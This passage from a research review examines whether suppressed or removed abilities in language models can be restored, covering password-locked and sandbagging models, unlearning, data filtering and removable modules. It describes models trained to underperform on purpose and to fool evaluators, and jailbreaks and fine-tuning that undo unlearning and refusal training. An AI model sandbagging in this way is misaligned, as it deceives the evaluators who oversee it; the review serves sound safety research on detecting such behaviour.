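| Password lock, code | No success in *The Elicitation Game* | Most of it, often from one demonstration (Greenblatt and colleagues) |
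| Broad imitation of a weaker model (Cedar) | Less than some honest models gained | All of it, from one demonstration (Taylor and colleagues) |
| Circuit-broken lock | At most 2%, with a soft prompt | At most 19% (Le and colleagues) |

Other text can restore an ability that only an instruction is suppressing. If a model has instead been trained to perform poorly unless it is given a password, prompts without the password restore little of the ability, and do so unreliably, especially when the answer is long. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples usually restores nearly all of it. A likely reason is that a prompt must happen to include something that unlocks the ability, whereas fine-tuning can change how the model responds to prompts.

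Experiments with random noise fit this pattern. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that adding noise to a sandbagging model's weights often raises its scores before further noise lowers them. In Taylor and colleagues' tests on models that had only been told to sandbag, the best noise setting typically doubled the score. It raised the score by an average of 9% on tasks where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging, compared with 4% where they were performing normally. On Le and colleagues' eleven password locks, noise recovered at most 3% of the gap.

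The evidence that prompts fail is weaker than the evidence that fine-tuning works. The blue team tried at most a few dozen prompts on each test, far fewer than the 1,500 attacks in FAR.AI's study. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against jailbreaks, and they advise against using those models to judge prompting. Le and colleagues say that earlier locks resist prompts only weakly, citing a 2025 paper by He, Duddu and Asokan. A determined attacker might therefore restore some of the hidden abilities with prompts alone.

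Such an attacker would also have less information than someone facing a refusal. A refusal shows that the model is withholding something, and the attacker can see at once when a new wording gets closer to an answer. A locked model gives a plausible wrong answer, which looks the same as one from a model that lacks the ability. This should make hidden abilities harder to find by trial and error, though it would also mislead the developer's own testers.

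None of this does much to protect an open-weight model, because its users can fine-tune it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning the most widely used way to recover hidden abilities.

### Whether artificial locks resemble real suppression

These results all come from locks that researchers installed on purpose, usually by briefly training a finished model. Such locks might be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that a password-locked model can follow one simple rule, while a real model's reasons for underperforming could depend on its situation in complicated ways. They had also trained their models to be good at the hidden task shortly before or during the locking, which may have made the ability easier to recover.

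To test part of this, the researchers trained very small models on an artificial task, applying a chain of simple functions to a row of numbers. Some models learned the task normally and got the lock afterwards, while others had the lock from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small. This eases the concern about when the lock is added, but it is weak evidence about large models or about a model that underperforms for its own reasons.

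Taylor and colleagues argue that the bias could be in either direction. A model that sandbagged in pursuit of a goal might adapt to attempts to elicit its abilities, making them harder to recover than Cedar's. It might also have to reason about when and how to underperform, and evaluators could catch it by reading that reasoning. Cedar did not need to reason about this because the red team had trained the behaviour in directly. Taylor and colleagues defend this choice as a fair model of a developer who sets out to fool evaluators, and as preparation for future systems that may not need to reason in writing. They think it is probably too pessimistic about detecting sandbagging in today's models, and they advise caution about their own good elicitation results.

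Jang and colleagues likewise describe the quick success of fine-tuning as "encouraging but expected", since narrow fine-tuning had created their locks. *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning* reports that strong locks are hard to make, as it was difficult to train models that kept sandbagging under even weak countermeasures. It also found that some training methods opened locks made by a system prompt only because they damaged the model's ability to follow system prompts. An evaluator who saw the score rise could easily have concluded that training had removed the model's disposition to sandbag.

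Natural cases would help settle the question, but there are few to study. In the noise experiments, one unmodified model underperformed without being told to, in a setting that rewarded low scores. Le and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether naturally occurring sandbagging has the simple structure that made most of their locks easy to open.

Deliberate suppression by a developer is closer to these experiments, and evaluators may soon encounter more of it. The leaked system prompt for Claude Fable 5.2 mentions an ability that Anthropic weakened in training, but not whether the training hid the ability or destroyed it. With a password-locked model, researchers can type the password and find out. Without a password, they have to try to restore the ability, and a failure could mean that it is gone or that they used the wrong method.

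## Experiments with knowledge removed from the weights

A password-locked model still has its hidden ability, so the right text or a little training can bring it back. If the knowledge were not in the weights, a prompt would have nothing to restore. Developers can try to train the knowledge out of a finished model, which is called *unlearning*, or keep it out of the training data from the start, which is called *filtering*. Unlearning usually takes much less compute because it does not require a new model, but researchers keep finding that the knowledge is still there afterwards.

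### Whether unlearned facts are gone

Unlearning methods change a model's weights until it does badly on one subject and about as well as before on others. *Gradient difference* reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text, which makes the model worse at predicting that text, and trains normally on other text. *RMU* pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction when the model processes the unwanted text. A third method trains the model on wrong answers.

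A low score after unlearning could mean that the model has lost the facts or only that it has stopped giving them. Sometimes prompts alone have shown that the facts were still there. Researchers recovered information from a model that had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter books just by changing the format of their questions, and others got past the unlearning method RMU with handwritten jailbreaks. Deeb and Roger (2024) cite both results in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* But failed prompts do not prove that a fact is gone, because nobody can try every prompt.

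They therefore defined removal in terms of the weights. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning process, then U has removed the fact only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would be no different, apart from chance variation.

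Since nobody can calculate this for a real model, Deeb and Roger estimated it with an experiment. They made Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, unlearn a set of facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of different 20th-century events. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the other fifth (157). If retraining on some facts brought back the others, those others must still have been in the weights.

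Most of them came back. Deeb and Roger measured

recovery = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

using only the held-out questions. Recovery was at least 88% for all three methods on facts from the model's original training, provided that unlearning had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. The measure does not subtract lucky guesses. On four-choice questions, a model that knew nothing would score about 25%, which is a recovery of 33% if the original model scores 75%. The actual results were still far above that.

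Since the retraining had not taught the model the held-out answers, it had evidently reversed a general tendency to answer such questions badly, and the facts themselves were intact. Harsher unlearning did little to prevent this. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining recovered much of the unlearned material.

For invented birthdays, however, which the researchers had just taught the model by fine-tuning, recovery was below 35% with two of the three methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which would make them easier to remove. Tests that plant facts in a model and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look better than it is. Deeb and Roger's own test can also miss hidden knowledge, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and retraining on some facts would then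 not uncover the rest.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model can retain knowledge that its outputs no longer reveal. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages almost exactly matched those of the English-only model, so that it appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They got the same result when they repeated the experiment with multiplication and division instead of Korean.

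A third model started with random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs. It later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, presumably because its weights had never held any Korean. Developers already use distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, to make cheaper models. Lee and colleagues therefore propose unlearning first and distilling afterwards. Distilling made all three unlearning methods they tried more durable, although RMU did less well on arithmetic, where the new model had a poorer example to copy.

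Distilling into a completely new model costs a lot of computing. To reduce the cost, the researchers only partly erase the old weights:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the old model to discard. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α makes the removal more durable, but the repair needs more computing. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. The process took 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining would have needed and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

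That is a real saving, but a developer spending 60% of the cost of a frontier model could not treat unlearning as a quick fix. The figures also come from small models and artificial tasks, although distillation also helped on WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge.

Removing knowledge from a finished model has remained difficult. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026) still described current unlearning methods as failing after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge into new "experts", sections of a network that the developer can later delete. When the researchers only directed new training on the subject into those experts and then deleted them, the rest of the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP because it had already learned the material. The full method also makes the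 original experts forget the material and steers relevant text towards the new ones, and less of the knowledge remained after deletion.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on the unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. They filtered the data to remove biology that experts consider relevant to bioweapons but harmless in itself, so that it could safely stand in for dangerous knowledge.

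The filter had two stages. Simple software first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed. A small classifier then processed the rest and rejected those it scored as too close to the unwanted subject. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocklist terms, which was 8.42% of the main training set.

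The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. When they had to judge possible answers to questions about the unwanted biology one at a time, they did no better than chance. They did somewhat better when they could see all the options together, possibly because tricks can work on multiple-choice tests. Always picking the longest answer, for example, scores 46% on the original version of the test, so O'Brien and colleagues had already removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

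The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the excluded kind of text, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps, often far fewer. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity. Le and colleagues had found that password locks built with circuit breaking were very hard to open by fine-tuning, so the durability of circuit breaking probably depends a lot on how developers apply it.

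The difference between filtering and circuit breaking makes sense if filtering removes knowledge and circuit breaking suppresses it. Almost any further training might disturb the suppression, but an attacker has to supply any knowledge that is missing. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology papers to the training data, but this did no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores.

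Filtering seems to work much less well on conduct. Other researchers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which don't depend on any particular fact. If so, removing antisemitic writing from Grok's training data might not have reliably prevented its posts of July 2025.

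### Information supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. A non-expert would find them hard without the abstract but trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well.

Filtering is limited because it removes facts but leaves the model able to read a passage and reason about it, which a model must be able to do to be useful. A prompt can therefore supply the missing facts, even though it cannot restore knowledge the model never learned. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a model that needs those facts in its prompt still does not *possess* the ability to answer. That distinction is useful for measuring what is in the weights, but it matters little to someone who only wants the answer.

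The attacker still needs the right document, or a model with a search tool that can find it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, which would then add little. This is a fair point when one abstract answers the question, but it is less reassuring if a model can combine dozens of papers that the user could not understand. The test did not measure whether a model can do this.

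Circuit breaking partly addressed this weakness. Circuit-broken models did badly on the questions even when the prompt contained the answer, and combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection overall. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract supplied in the prompt. However, an attacker limited to text cannot fine-tune the model, and a company running the model on its own service could also use a safety classifier to check whatever the attacker pastes in.

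### Filters at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic tested filtering on its own models in 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless skills. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed

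(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of the model's advantage over guessing. This is weak evidence for filtering as a barrier, since two thirds of the advantage remained and the unfiltered model had little of it to begin with. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the rest.

They also found that a classifier's test results can be misleading. The classifier that best sorted test documents written by a language model took too much compute to run on everything, so they tried it as a second check on what a classifier that needed less had flagged. With this check, the filtered model did slightly better on the harmful questions than the unfiltered one, so real web pages evidently differ from the test documents.

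OpenAI has filtered the training data for at least one released model. The documentation for OpenAI's open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), mentions removing harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies disclose very little about such work, partly for competitive reasons.

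### Removable parts

Every data filter makes mistakes, and a few missed documents may be enough to teach a large model something dangerous. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced an alternative in which the model trains on all the data, but developers control which of its parts learn from which data.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed this into a method and tested it on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small section of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only the weights in those sections. The researchers switched the sections off during training on some of the other articles, so that the rest of the model learned to work without those weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

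They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture that was half biology and counted the steps until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model:

| How the biology was removed | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment too | 350 | 92 million |
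| Deleting the reserved sections | 350 | 92 million |

Deletion was as durable as the strictest filter, and it left the model with more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. It also worked better when labels were missing. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Once the reserved section had begun to specialise in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed that section. The method needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general performance.

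Working with Anthropic, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. They trained a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of its subject almost as well as never training on that subject. Any combination of the four modules can be kept or deleted, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model, while filtering would take 16 runs.

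Roland and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on harmful data. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while a model treated with an unlearning method returned almost to the level of one trained on all the data. When half the labels were missing, GRAM removed knowledge better than filtering did.

In tests of models with up to 5 billion parameters, larger models fell further behind unrestricted models of the same size on the deleted subject. But they still performed better on that subject than smaller models with the same knowledge removed. The danger depends on this absolute ability rather than on the gap with an unrestricted model.

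No prompt can restore a deleted module. But a company that offers the full version to some customers has to protect the software that decides who gets it. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it at frontier scale. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out a dangerous task.

### The weakened ability in Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic reportedly weakened one of Claude Fable 5.2's abilities, which may be an example of a restriction in the weights of a model already on sale. 新智元, citing the leaked system prompt, identifies the ability as optimising accelerator kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on AI chips. The outlet suggests that the real aim, despite the stated safety reasons, was to stop other companies from using Claude to speed up their own AI training.

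One outlet reported this from a leaked file, and it remains unconfirmed. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the training summary in the new system card and earlier ones. That is slight evidence against the outlet's claim, but a general summary could easily omit one weakened skill.

Anthropic's earlier restriction on related work makes the report more plausible. The system card for the original Fable 5, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), describes measures that made Claude less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, including the design of AI chips. Anthropic said it did this because recent models could accelerate their own development. However, limiting a model's help with certain requests is different from removing its knowledge.

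Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). So if training weakened the ability, it did so for the vetted customers who use Mythos 5.2 as well.

The leaked prompt also instructs the model to doubt its own judgement on such tasks, so poor work in Claude Code could come from the prompt and not the weights. Running the model without that prompt would show which. If it still did badly, someone with access to the weights could fine-tune it on some kernel problems and test it on unrelated ones, much as Deeb and Roger did with facts. A large recovery after a few examples would suggest that the ability had only been hidden.

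Outsiders who can only prompt the model have a weaker test. They can paste technical documentation into the prompt, but better answers would show only that the documentation helped, not whether the model had once learned its contents.

### Legitimate users, missing facts and retraining

Removing knowledge also takes it away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers who use virology and network defenders who study how attacks work. Shilov and colleagues found that filtering out biology articles also made their model somewhat worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. They report that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the unwanted documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted.

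O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of a closed model a database of the missing material, which would make the model's ability to use supplied information an advantage. GRAM could serve these users more directly, since the full version has learned the subject in training. But the developer has to choose the subjects before training, and Anthropic concedes that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

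*Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* raises the related worry that a strong model could work out the missing facts from the ones it still has. These experiments can't settle the question, because they used models far weaker than today's best. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing, so models of that strength could probably fill some gaps in a textbook. But they could not deduce experimental results that depend on unpredictable details of biology, so filtering should keep those results out of a model's reach for longer than general methods.

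With an open-weight model, the attacker can retrain the model. The strictly filtered model trained by Shilov and colleagues caught up after 92 million tokens of biology, and the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is little computing, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. Producing WMDP and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000, and a genuinely dangerous collection would need rarer expertise.

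Even so, filtering is far harder for an attacker to undo than refusal training, which Qi and colleagues undid with a few fine-tuning updates. But someone who already has the dangerous documents may not need to retrain a filtered model, because they can put the relevant ones in the prompt.
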